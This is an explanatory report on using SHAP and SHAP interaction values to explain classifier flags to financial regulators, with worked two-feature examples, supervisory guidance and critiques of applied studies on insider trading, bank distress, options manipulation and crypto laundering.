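# Explaining Classifier Flags to Regulators with SHAP Interaction Values

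## Classifier flags, risk scores and Shapley values

A classifier is a computer model that learns from past examples to sort cases into categories. Financial regulators and the firms they oversee run classifiers over trades, accounts, banks and companies to find the few that a person should examine more closely. A case that the classifier marks is called a flag. Whoever has to act on a flag or answer for it will want to know why the classifier marked this case and not thousands of others. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods that partly answers this question by dividing the number behind a flag among the pieces of information that went into the model. SHAP interaction values, a later extension, also separate out what two pieces of information contribute jointly.

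### From features to a flag

A classifier takes as input a row of features for each case, such as the size of a trade, a bank's capital ratio, or the number of days between a purchase and a company announcement. People choose the features, often by studying what past offenders did. *Detecting Insider Trading in the Era of Big Data and Machine Learning*, a study of account-level trading data, drew typical features of insider trading from earlier regulatory actions and then used machine learning to identify suspicious insiders. Developers also need a label for each past case, which records the outcome the model should predict, such as an enforcement action. Training adjusts the model so that its output separates cases with that outcome from those without it as well as possible.

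That output is a single number, the score. Many classifiers calculate it in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the predicted probability that the case has the label. A probability of 50% corresponds to a log-odds score of 0, 90% to about 2.2, 10% to about −2.2, and 1% to about −4.6. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a model can add any number of contributions without producing a probability above 100%. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting point.

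A model with only two yes/no features is enough to show the arithmetic. Let A be 1 for a large trade and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 for a trade just before a company announcement and 0 otherwise. The score is

score = −4 + A + B + 3AB

The product AB equals 1 only when both features are present, so the last term adds 3 to the score only when they occur together. Explaining a score also requires comparing the flagged case with a group of cases. Suppose that each feature is present in 10% of this comparison group, independently of the other.

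| Large trade (A) | Just before an announcement (B) | Share of comparison group | Score | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 81% | −4 | 1.8% |
| yes | no | 9% | −3 | 4.7% |
| no | yes | 9% | −3 | 4.7% |
| yes | yes | 1% | 1 | 73.1% |

A threshold turns the score into a flag. With the threshold at 0, the classifier flags the one case in a hundred that has both features. If the regulator moves the threshold to −3.5, the classifier flags nineteen in a hundred, although no score has changed. SHAP divides up the score without taking the threshold into account. A full explanation of why a case was flagged therefore also needs the reason for the choice of threshold, which usually depends partly on how many cases the staff can examine and how bad it would be to miss one.

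Real classifiers have far more features, and for data in rows and columns the usual model is a set of boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of yes/no tests, such as whether a trade is above a certain size or came within two days of an announcement, that ends in a number. The two-feature model above fits into one small tree whose end values are −4, −3, −3 and 1. Boosting builds many such trees in turn, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. A case's score is the sum of the end values it reaches across all the trees. Because one test can follow another within a tree, the effect of a large trade can depend on its timing without a programmer writing a term like 3AB. This improves accuracy, but it also means that nobody can read the reasons for a score off a thousand trees. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, called tree-based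 models the most popular non-linear models of the day, and on their three medical datasets boosted trees predicted better than both linear models and neural networks. Neupane and Griva (2025), in *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach*, used a popular version of the technique to detect unlawful insider trades.

### The regulator's model and the firm's model

Some of these classifiers belong to the regulator. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, screens trading with a system called ALMA, which its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024*, describes as a set of algorithms for identifying potentially suspicious trading. From the project's start in 2017, BaFin had ALMA extract price-relevant information from company announcements to find insider trading, so feature B is more realistic than it looks. In May 2024 BaFin added a machine-learning algorithm, trained on more than 1,500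 records of real, conspicuous trading patterns that its staff had investigated over the previous five years. A year later BaFin's president, Mark Branson, said that the system's results had become more accurate, according to Reuters' *German financial watchdog* (2025), though this is BaFin's assessment of its own system.

American agencies have a longer history of screening trades by computer. The Securities and Exchange Commission set up an Analysis and Detection Center in 2010 to search billions of rows of trading data for people who repeatedly traded at the right moment before corporate news. Fortune (2016) reported that by late 2016 the center's work had led to nine insider trading cases, about 7% of those the agency had brought since 2014. In October 2026 Michael Selig, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, said his agency was building AI to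 police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). The uses are also spreading beyond trade screening. In December, Davis (2026) reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies were using AI to monitor exposures and communications.

A flag from any such system is a reason to investigate, and investigations often end without a finding of wrongdoing. In 2024 BaFin completed 20 insider trading investigations, whatever had prompted them, and dropped 11. It passed the other nine, which concerned 48 people, to prosecutors or its own fines unit. Prosecutors and courts finished 37 insider cases that year. They closed 21 for lack of proof, and four ended in prison sentences.

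Other classifiers belong to regulated firms, and the regulator reviews them. A bank might use one to flag risky borrowers or suspicious accounts, or use a model to help calculate the capital it must hold. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing explanations* that Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, has used machine learning to calculate its regulatory capital for credit risk. They write that supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the AI models they use for critical activities, partly so that somebody can check whether the outputs are appropriate and partly to keep the firm accountable for them.

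An explanation is calculated the same way in both settings, but a regulator that owns the model can rerun it on altered inputs and choose its own comparison group. A regulator reviewing a firm's model may start with an explanation that the firm has prepared. The firm will already have made those choices, and it has an interest in how the result looks.

### The Shapley value

SHAP is based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026), a talk for American insurance regulators, illustrates it with three people in a kayak. Together, Alice, Bob and Carol paddle 9 km in an hour. Alone, Alice paddles 5 km, Bob 4 and Carol 6. In pairs, Alice and Bob cover 7 km, Alice and Carol 8, and Bob and Carol 7. Shapley's method calculates how many of the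 9 km to credit to Alice.

Alice's contribution depends on when she gets in. She adds 5 km if she is first into the empty boat, 3 km if only Bob is already there, 2 km if only Carol is, and 2 km if both are. Shapley proposed averaging over all the orders in which the crew could board. Of the six possible orders, Alice is first in two, last in two, second after Bob in one and second after Carol in one, so her average is (5 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2)/6, or 3⅙ km. The same calculation gives Bob 2⅙ km and Carol 3⅔ km, and the three shares add up to 9 km.

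In a classifier the features take the place of the paddlers and the score takes the place of the distance. For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all features, S is any group of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in that group, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The term in square brackets is the change in the score when feature i joins the group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For Alice, the fractions are ⅓ for the empty boat, ⅙ for Bob alone, ⅙ for Carol alone and ⅓ for Bob and Carol together. Sheh's slides mistakenly describe these weights as favoring bigger teams. Every group size gets the same total weight,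 which is ⅓ in this example.

The value function, v, is the part of the formula with no obvious counterpart in the kayak example. Bob can stay on the shore, but most models cannot run with an input missing, so someone has to define v as a rule for what the model predicts when only some features are known. A simple rule keeps the known features at their values for the case in question and averages the score over the comparison group's values for the rest. Other rules can give different answers, though the main ones agree when the features are independent, as in the two-feature model.

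Calculating Shapley values directly is also impractical for large models, because a model with 100 features has more than 10³⁰ groups to consider. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents a faster method for tree models that tracks all the groups at once as it moves down each tree and gives the same values as the full calculation. It took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. That speed is a large part of why an agency could attach SHAP values to every flag it raises.

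### Two features, two equal values

The two-feature model needs only four values of v. With nothing known, the expected score is the average over the comparison group:

v(none) = −4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 3 × 0.01 = −3.77

This is the base value, from which every explanation starts. Once it is known that the trade was large, A is 1 and B still has its 10% chance:

v(A) = −4 + 1 + 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = −2.6

By symmetry v(B) is also −2.6. With both features known, v(A,B) is simply the score of the flagged case, 1.

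The two features can be added in two orders. If A comes first, it raises the expected score by 1.17, from −3.77 to −2.6, and B then raises it by 3.6, from −2.6 to 1. If B comes first, B adds 1.17 and A adds 3.6. Each feature's SHAP value is therefore (1.17 + 3.6)/2 = 2.385, and together they account for the full difference of 4.77 between the base value and the score. An investigator would see something like −3.77 for a typical case, +2.385 for a large trade and +2.385 for trading just before an announcement, giving a total of 1, which is flagged because it is above the threshold of 0.

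### What the three properties require

Averaging over orders sounds fair, but so might other schemes. The argument for this one comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. They showed that six existing explanation methods all had the same form, a starting value plus one number per feature, and that within this class only the Shapley values have three properties at once. Their proof leans on a result that the economist H. Peyton Young published in 1985. (Anyone programming the formula from their paper should take the weights from its passage on Shapley regression values, because in the main theorem the count is off by one.)

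Local accuracy means that the base value and the attributions add up exactly to the score, so no part of the score can be hidden in a remainder. In the example, −3.77 + 2.385 + 2.385 = 1.

Missingness means that a feature missing from the input gets an attribution of zero. It is close to a bookkeeping rule, and Lundberg and colleagues later called it trivial because all the earlier methods satisfied it too. A feature whose value is 0 is not missing, however, and can get a nonzero attribution. For example, a large trade with no announcement soon after it scores −3. The same calculation as before gives A an attribution of 1.035 and B one of −0.265, because learning that the trade did not come just before an announcement lowers the expected score. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) uses the name "missingness" for a different condition, namely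 that a feature gets zero if it never changes the expected prediction, whatever else is known. Shapley values also satisfy this condition, which game theorists call the dummy player property.

Consistency is the most important property. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are already known, then that feature's attribution must not fall. A method without this property is hard to justify, yet such methods were in use. Lundberg, Erion and Lee gave an example with two small trees that predict the risk of a disease. In the first tree, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, and almost 0 for everyone else. The second tree is the same except that a cough adds 10, so the risk is 90 with both symptoms and 10 with a cough alone. Each combination of symptoms applies to a quarter of the patients, so the average risk is 20 in the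 first tree and 25 in the second.

An older method, due to Saabas, walks down the tree and credits each test with the change in the average at that step. The original tree tests for fever first, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. The altered tree tests for cough first, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. Cough's credit therefore drops from 40 to 25 even though cough matters more in the altered tree. Shapley values avoid this because they average over both orders instead of using only the tree's order. They give 30 to each symptom in the original tree, and 35 to cough and 30 to fever in the altered one. Regulators need consistency to make meaningful comparisons between features, or between this year's model and last year's.

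*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the uniqueness result as holding only once the value function is fixed. The theorem doesn't determine which value function to use, so two analysts can both apply the formula correctly and still report different Shapley values for the same flag if they choose different value functions.

### What the equal values leave open

It is hard to object to an equal split between two features that play the same role in the model. Lundberg and colleagues showed the original fever-and-cough tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. However, a fair split can still leave out what an investigator most wants to know.

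Another classifier has the score −4.3 + 2.65A + 2.65B. It is additive, meaning that each term depends on one feature and nothing extra is added when both features occur together. Its average score over the same comparison group is −3.77. It gives the flagged case a score of 1, with SHAP values of 2.385 for A and 2.385 for B. All these numbers match those in the original model's explanation, so nobody could tell from the explanation which model raised the flag.

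The models themselves differ. In the additive model, a large trade always adds 2.65 to the score. In the original, it adds 1 on an ordinary day and 4 just before an announcement. An investigator with a flag from the additive model can reasonably treat size and timing as two separate grounds for suspicion. With a flag from the original model, the score is high mostly because the trade was both large and made just before an announcement, so investigating its size alone would be a poor use of time. A method that reports one number per feature has to divide the effect of a combination among the features involved, so it doesn't show how much of the 4.77 difference between the flagged trade and a typical one comes from the combination.

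## What regulators ask an explanation to show, and where attributions have been used

SHAP values hide the effect of a combination of features, and how much this matters depends on what the regulator wants to know. A request to "explain the flag" could mean at least four questions: why the model gave this case a high score, whether the model is sound, whether the agency or firm treated the party lawfully, and whether the party did anything wrong. SHAP values help directly with the first question, somewhat with the second and third, and almost not at all with the fourth.

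### Four questions behind one request

Lundberg and Lee built SHAP to explain the score, so it addresses the first question directly. Its attributions still depend on the comparison group and the value function, and they leave out the threshold.

Soundness is harder to show. A sound model predicts what its developers meant it to predict, for reasons likely to hold in future cases. Attributions can expose a bad reason. For instance, if a fraud model gets much of its score from the calendar year of the transaction, it may have learned more about how the training data was collected than about fraud. A list of sensible-looking features is much weaker evidence that a model is sound, because SHAP values add up exactly to any model's score, good or bad. Finding out whether the flags are right requires comparing them with what investigators later established.

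To treat applicants lawfully, a lender might have to avoid using certain characteristics, give reasons for a refusal, or let the applicant contest it, depending on which law applies. An attribution can show that the model used a forbidden characteristic if that characteristic is one of its features. It can't show that a model without the feature is lawful, because a model with no input for ethnicity can still treat ethnic groups differently through home addresses. The explanation would list the address like any other feature. An attribution also doesn't record what the staff did with the score.

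SHAP values can suggest what to investigate first, but the evidence of guilt or innocence has to come from elsewhere. Suppose two traders each buy heavily the day before an announcement, one because of a tip from inside the company and the other under an instruction she gave her broker months earlier. If the model's inputs are the same for both traders, their scores and SHAP values are too. In both cases, the attributions could lead an investigator to ask first why the trader bought so much that day.

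### What supervisory bodies recommend

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote a September 2025 paper on explainability for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that supports financial supervisors worldwide. The views in it are their own. They define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. Their examples are questions about the score, such as why a model recommended accepting a credit application. They also distinguish local explanations, which identify the inputs behind one output, from global explanations, which describe how the model behaves overall. They think regulators care more about global explanations and individual customers care more about local ones. That fits a supervisor reviewing a bank's credit model, but an agency that runs its own surveillance model also needs local explanations,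 because its staff open investigations one flag at a time.

The paper lists five limitations of explanation methods, including SHAP. An explanation may not faithfully represent the model's decision. It may change drastically after a small change in the inputs, and it may not hold for a wider population. There is no universally accepted measure of whether it is correct or complete. A misleading explanation can also look plausible. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues drew these points from the research literature, not from trials on supervisory models, so the list does not show how often these problems occur.

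An explanation can look unstable only because the model's score jumps. Suppose that a "large" trade in the two-feature model means one over $1 million. A trade made just before an announcement then scores 1 if it is slightly over $1 million and −3 if it is slightly under. Between the first trade and the second, the attribution for size falls from 2.385 to −0.265. The attribution for timing also falls, from 2.385 to 1.035, even though the timing is the same, because of the interaction term 3AB. An examiner who sees an explanation change sharply should check whether the score did too before concluding that SHAP is unstable.

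The lack of an accepted way to measure an explanation's correctness is a bigger problem for a regulator reviewing another firm's model, because the regulator may find it hard to tell a selective explanation from an honest one.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that, for critical decisions, regulators could require models that are explainable by design, or at least sufficiently informative explanation methods for models that are not. They doubt that one method will be enough for a complex model, so they propose using several. Under their proposal, firms would set explainability standards for each use, document how they meet them, and justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs. If a complex model is clearly and significantly better but falls somewhat short of the standard, the firm could still use it with safeguards such as frequent stability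 tests, human oversight and automatic cut-offs for extreme situations. They are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital. A regulator might allow these only for certain exposures, or set a stricter floor on the resulting capital requirement.

Such a suite might pair SHAP with a counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. Unlike SHAP, a counterfactual takes the threshold into account, showing that the trade would not have been flagged if it had been smaller or on another day. The same is true under the additive model that gave identical SHAP values, so a plain counterfactual doesn't distinguish the two models either. Reporting the new scores would distinguish them, because removing one feature lowers the score by 4 in the original model and by 2.65 in the additive one.

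According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests in its July 2025 paper on AI that insurers might deploy complex AI systems only alongside tools such as Shapley values or LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case. The association warns that these techniques have limits, and suggests that insurers consider simpler models where the risks are high or the tools fall short. It also wants explanations to suit their readers, with more technical detail for auditors and supervisors than for policyholders.

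One of the association's sample explanations for consumers attributes a premium to driving history (40% impact), vehicle type (30%) and location (20%). Such percentages are easy to read but can lose the direction of each effect. For example, the large trade with no announcement soon after it scores 0.77 above the base value, with attributions of 1.035 for size and −0.265 for timing. As shares of the 0.77, these are 134% and −34%, which would confuse most readers. If the firm ignores the signs, it can report 80% and 20%, but a reader will probably conclude that both features raised the score.

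### Guidance and law at the end of 2026

In the United States, the main reference for fifteen years was the 2011 guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. The federal bank regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) also supersedes a 2021 statement on the models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its examiners' booklet on models, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that when a model's conceptual soundness was difficult to evaluate, the booklet called for a decision on whether the model was explainable enough for its specific use.

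The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, mentions explanation only briefly. It suggests "interpretability measures" or benchmarking against other models where these are more practical than evaluating a model's theoretical construction, but it names no specific method. The guidance covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a boosted-tree classifier but not to a fixed rule, such as flagging every cash deposit over a set amount. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets and will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. An American bank that attaches SHAP values to its flags is therefore choosing a method that this guidance doesn't require. That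 may change, since the OCC said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) asks for more in *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on May 1, 2027, and applies to all federally regulated financial institutions in proportion to their risk. Under the guideline, institutions should set explainability requirements, which may vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and potential effect on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers should evaluate whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. When the institution deploys the model, it should communicate the explanations to the appropriate people. Stakeholders had requested more guidance on explainability during the consultation, according to the letter accompanying the guideline. Like the American agencies, OSFI leaves the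 choice of method to the institution.

Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, someone subject to a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems has the right to ask the organization that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, but the right applies even if a human took part, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. SHAP values could help explain the main elements but not the system's role, which depends on how staff used the score. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness but excludes those that detect financial fraud. A refused borrower therefore has a clearer claim to an explanation than a customer whose payment a fraud detector stopped.

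Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. Shortly before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives December 2, 2027, as the new date for Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, as they apply to the listed high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this account its own date has not moved. But the right applies only if a system counts as high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are in the postponed part of Chapter III. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

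Supervisors also lack a common, practical way to check firms' explanations. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor*, a partnership with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, aims to build a prototype that supervisors could use to examine a model's transparency, fairness and robustness themselves. Firms would remain responsible for explaining their models, and the project does not aim to set definitive standards. Its last published update, in August 2025, listed it as ongoing and included no results.

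### Bank distress and options manipulation

Research on bank supervision was using Shapley values by 2019, when Joel Suss and Henry Treitel of the Bank of England published *Predicting Bank Distress in the UK with Machine Learning*. They trained models on confidential returns that banks file with regulators, and measured distress using supervisors' assessments of how risky each bank was between 2006 and 2012. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, did better than the other models they tried, including conventional regression. They used Shapley values to see which inputs drove the predictions. Because the distress label came from supervisors' assessments, those values describe what is associated with supervisors' concern about a bank, which is not quite the same as the bank failing.

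For interactions, Suss and Treitel used the H-statistic, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in 2008, instead of pairwise Shapley values. It measures how much a model's average joint response to two features differs from the sum of its average responses to each feature alone. The square of the statistic is the share of the variance in the joint response that the separate responses do not explain. In the two-feature model, the variance of the joint response over the comparison group is 0.377. The separate responses leave 0.073 of that unexplained, so the squared statistic is 0.19. In the additive model it is 0.

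The H-statistic distinguishes two models that have identical SHAP values for the flagged case. However, it averages over the whole comparison group, in which 99% of cases lack the combination, so it can't measure how much the combination added to one score. Suss and Treitel presented their model as a tool supervisors could use, not one already in use.

In *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, Chen and Hybinette (2026) came closer to explaining individual flags. They looked for manipulation in options on BANKNIFTY, an index of Indian bank shares. In a contested interim order, India's securities regulator had alleged that on 18 days in 2023 and 2024, aggressive trading moved the index to benefit large options positions.

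Chen and Hybinette's detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them. A large rebuilding error marks an unusual row of data. The detector learns without labels, so it is not strictly a classifier, but it also produces a score that a threshold turns into a flag. Its three features were the option's price, its implied volatility (the size of the future price swings that the option's price suggests), and the speed at which its Delta (how much the option's price moves with the index) was changing. They trained the detector on data from 2022, set the alert thresholds on data from 2023, and fixed them before examining any label from 2024.

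In 2024 the detector raised alerts on 41 of 209 trading days, including all ten that the regulator had identified. Only one of the six other models tested also found all ten. At least 24% of the alerts were right, and the share would be higher if any of the other 31 days involved manipulation. The regulator began by selecting the 30 most profitable days for close review, so it could have missed manipulation that earned less.

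Three features give only eight groups of known features, so Chen and Hybinette could calculate exact SHAP values for 64 rows from each alert day, 2,624 rows in all. Option price made up 40.5% of the total absolute attribution, implied volatility 39.0% and the speed of Delta 20.5%. They concluded that the detector responds to a joint disturbance of all three. Values for single features can't establish this, just as they couldn't distinguish the two-feature model from the additive one. The study doesn't report pairwise interaction values, which would have tested the conclusion and can be calculated from the eight expected errors already computed for each row.

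Chen and Hybinette also compared the 31 unconfirmed alerts with the regulator's ten days. The mix of attributions had a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. They took this as consistent with manipulation that the order had missed, but allowed that extreme days in general might have the same mix. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a day on which all three features contributed equally would score 0.96 against the average mix across all the alerts. The same detector picked out all 41 days, which also made some resemblance likely. Attributions for days without alerts would have been a useful comparison.

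On one of the ten days, July 10, the index hardly moved in the final hour. The regulator's own data, which identify who is trading, showed the alleged conduct, trading that made up more than 35% of the market's volume that hour in futures on the index's member shares. None of the detector's three features records who traded, so an explanation of the alert could not have identified a suspect. Chen and Hybinette call the system's output "a review priority, not a verdict", which seems right. They used public market data and did not report that any supervisor had used the attributions.

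### Do SHAP's properties match audit requirements?

In *SHARC*, Vadrevu (2026) makes a stronger claim for SHAP, arguing that its mathematical properties correspond directly to what regulators need from a model's documentation. The model estimates a bank's stressed value-at-risk, roughly the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred under a crisis scenario. This is a capital figure, not a flag, but the argument would also apply to flags if it were correct. The argument relies on four properties of SHAP.

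| Property | Vadrevu's regulatory reading | What the property guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | The explanation accounts for every basis point of the capital figure | The base value and the attributions add up to the model's output |
| Efficiency | No capital remains unexplained | The same sum, stated as a difference from the base value |
| Missingness | Features absent from the scenario contribute nothing | A feature missing from the input gets zero, but a feature whose value is 0 may not |
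| Consistency | A larger shock cannot produce a smaller contribution | If the model changes so that a feature always adds at least as much as before, the feature's attribution does not fall |

Local accuracy and efficiency amount to one property, which is useful to an auditor but also holds for badly built models. Vadrevu misreads consistency, which compares two models on the same case, by applying it to two inputs in the same model. A model that has learned to flag cash deposits just below a $10,000 reporting limit might add 2 to the score for a deposit of $9,900 and nothing for one of $15,000. SHAP would then correctly give the larger deposit the smaller attribution. An auditor who took consistency to mean that larger inputs always get larger attributions would mistake this for an error. Worse, the auditor might accept SHAP as proof that a model responds sensibly to larger inputs when nobody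 has tested whether it does.

Vadrevu's empirical check is also less clear-cut than the paper suggests. Vadrevu expected the stock indexes with the deepest shocks to contribute most to the capital figure in each of three scenarios. In the West Asia war scenario, Hong Kong's Hang Seng index had the deepest shock, at −45%, but the Euro Stoxx 50, at −40%, was the main driver. There may be a good reason, such as a larger holding of European shares, but under Vadrevu's own governance rules, a mismatch between the ranking and the size of the shocks is grounds for reviewing the scenario. The study reports no pairwise values, which would have shown whether losses in different markets compounded each other, and no evidence that a supervisor accepted the explanations.

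### Laundering chains and other relational patterns

Money launderers often split funds among many accounts and then move them through several more. Na, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* that SHAP is fundamentally unable to represent such a scheme, because it divides a score among separate features, while a transfer is usually suspicious for its place in a chain. They applied SHAP to a boosted-tree model of cryptocurrency transactions and found that transfer value, year and day of the week were among the most important features. A high value could mean a theft, a step in a laundering operation or a legitimate transfer by a wealthy customer.

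That explanation would be of little help to an investigator, mostly because of the model's inputs. They described each transaction by its own attributes and did not explicitly represent the links between transactions, so no explanation method could have recovered a chain of them. SHAP did reveal that the model relied on the year and the day of the week, a warning sign about its soundness that a validator would want to know about. If the inputs had included the number of accounts that received the money within an hour, SHAP could have given that number an attribution, and an interaction value could have shown whether it mattered mainly for large transfers.

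Pairwise interaction values do not fully answer the objection. A laundering pattern may require many recipients, rapid onward transfers and a common final destination together, and pairwise values split the effect of this three-way combination among pairs. They also cannot show the order of events unless a feature records it. Na and colleagues did not test interaction values, so their study does not show how much of the problem these would solve.

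Their alternative matches each transaction to a path through a graph of expert knowledge about types of financial crime, and presents the result as a written rationale. They showed 24 professionals two flagged cases, each with both this rationale and a summary of the transaction's features. The participants rated the rationale higher on measures including trust, usefulness and clarity. The ratings may partly reflect the format, since the rationale was a narrative and the summary was a list. They also measure only the participants' impressions of the explanations, not faithfulness to the model. Some of the reported p-values are too low. For trust in the second case, the reported p-value is below 0.001, but a t-value of 2.298 with 24 participants gives about 0.03.

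The Travel Rule of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, requires providers to pass on information that identifies the sender and recipient of a transfer. It doesn't prescribe how to explain a classifier's flags. Na and colleagues nonetheless read it as requiring an interpretable rationale for every flagged transaction, and they present their work as a response to it.

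A more basic problem is that the system chooses the path most similar to the transaction and to related news events, without measuring how much that path changed the model's score. The rationale can therefore describe a real laundering technique that had little to do with the flag. An investigator might still get a good lead from it, but she would need an explanation tied to the score to know why the model flagged the transaction.

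## Choosing the score scale, the comparison group and the treatment of absent features

An attribution has no definite meaning until the score scale, the comparison group, and the rule for features with unknown values are set. If nobody chooses them, the software uses its defaults. Each choice can change a flag's attributions even when the model and the case stay the same.

### Log-odds, probability or the flag itself

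For the flagged trade in the two-feature model, the explanation in log-odds starts at −3.77, adds 2.385 for size and 2.385 for timing, and ends at 1. The endpoints correspond to probabilities of 2.3% and 73.1%. Most readers find probabilities easier, but converting each attribution into its share of the 71-point rise fails because a step in log-odds changes the probability more in the middle of the scale than near the ends. The first 2.385 takes the probability from 2.3% to 20.0%, and the second takes it from 20.0% to 73.1%. Size and timing have equal attributions, but one would get 18 points and the other 53, depending only on which the analyst added first.

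Log-odds attributions convert into factors that multiply the odds, so each attribution of 2.385 multiplies them by about 10.9, whichever is applied first. But each attribution is a share of a total, not the effect of a large trade on any particular day.

An analyst who wants attributions in probability has to calculate them from probabilities from the start. The base value is then 3.0%, the average probability in the comparison group, and each feature of the flagged trade gets 35.0 points. Changing the scale does no harm here because the two features play the same role. The choice of scale matters more for the large trade with no announcement soon after. In log-odds, size gets 1.035 and timing gets −0.265, so timing offsets about a quarter of the effect of size. In probability, they get 5.6 and −3.9 points, so timing offsets about 70% of it. The absence of an announcement rules out the only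 combination with a high probability, which has a much larger relative effect on the probability scale.

The scale can even change an attribution's sign. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, studied a model that is additive in log-odds and has two independent, normally distributed features. When both features are at their averages, both attributions are zero in log-odds. In probability, both are positive if the average log-odds score is above zero and, by symmetry, negative if it is below zero, as it would be in most screening models. A feature with an average value can therefore seem to count in a party's favor only because knowing the value rules out an extreme one. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) plotted the same model's attributions on both scales and showed that the ranking of features across a whole model can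 change too.

Probability is least informative for the highest scores, which are often the ones a regulator cares about most. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of two overlapping pieces of evidence for the same prediction. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability only from 98.9% to 94.3%. For flags, it is probably better to calculate attributions in log-odds and state the starting and final probabilities beside them. The choice of scale also affects the interaction values.

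A third option is to explain the flag itself, counting a flagged case as 1 and any other case as 0. With the threshold at 0, the base value is 1%, the share of the comparison group that the classifier flags, and each feature gets 49.5 points. With the threshold at −3.5, the base value is 19% and each feature gets 40.5 points. Unlike the other two scales, this one takes the threshold into account. However, it treats a case barely over the threshold like one far above it. Kumar and Chandran also point out that the attributions jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical cases can get very different explanations.

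The label "log-odds" is incomplete, because the software can average before or after converting probabilities to log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, give the example of log-odds that are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but the log-odds of the average probability are only 1.05. For the flagged trade, averaging probabilities before converting gives a base value of −3.46 and attributions of 2.23. In this report, SHAP values in log-odds always come from averaging the log-odds directly.

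### Which cases to compare with

Suppose that the analyst compares the same flagged trade with a different group, in which half the trades are large and half come just before an announcement, independently of each other. The base value is now

v(none) = −4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = −2.25

and v(A) = −4 + 1 + 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = −1. Size adds 1.25 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its attribution is 1.625, down from 2.385. Timing gets the same. The trade still scores 1, but its features are less unusual in this company.

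| Comparison group | Base value | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trades, each feature present in 10% | −3.77 | 2.385 | 2.385 |
| Each feature present in 50% | −2.25 | 1.625 | 1.625 |
| Peers who mostly make large trades (size 90%, timing 10%) | −2.73 | 0.265 | 3.465 |
| Trades just below the threshold, half large and half well timed | −3 | 2 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 1, so an analyst can't use local accuracy to choose the comparison group. The choice depends on the question being asked. Comparing the case with all screened cases explains why it stands out among them. This comparison suits an agency deciding which flags to examine first, or a validator who needs the same standard of comparison for every flag.

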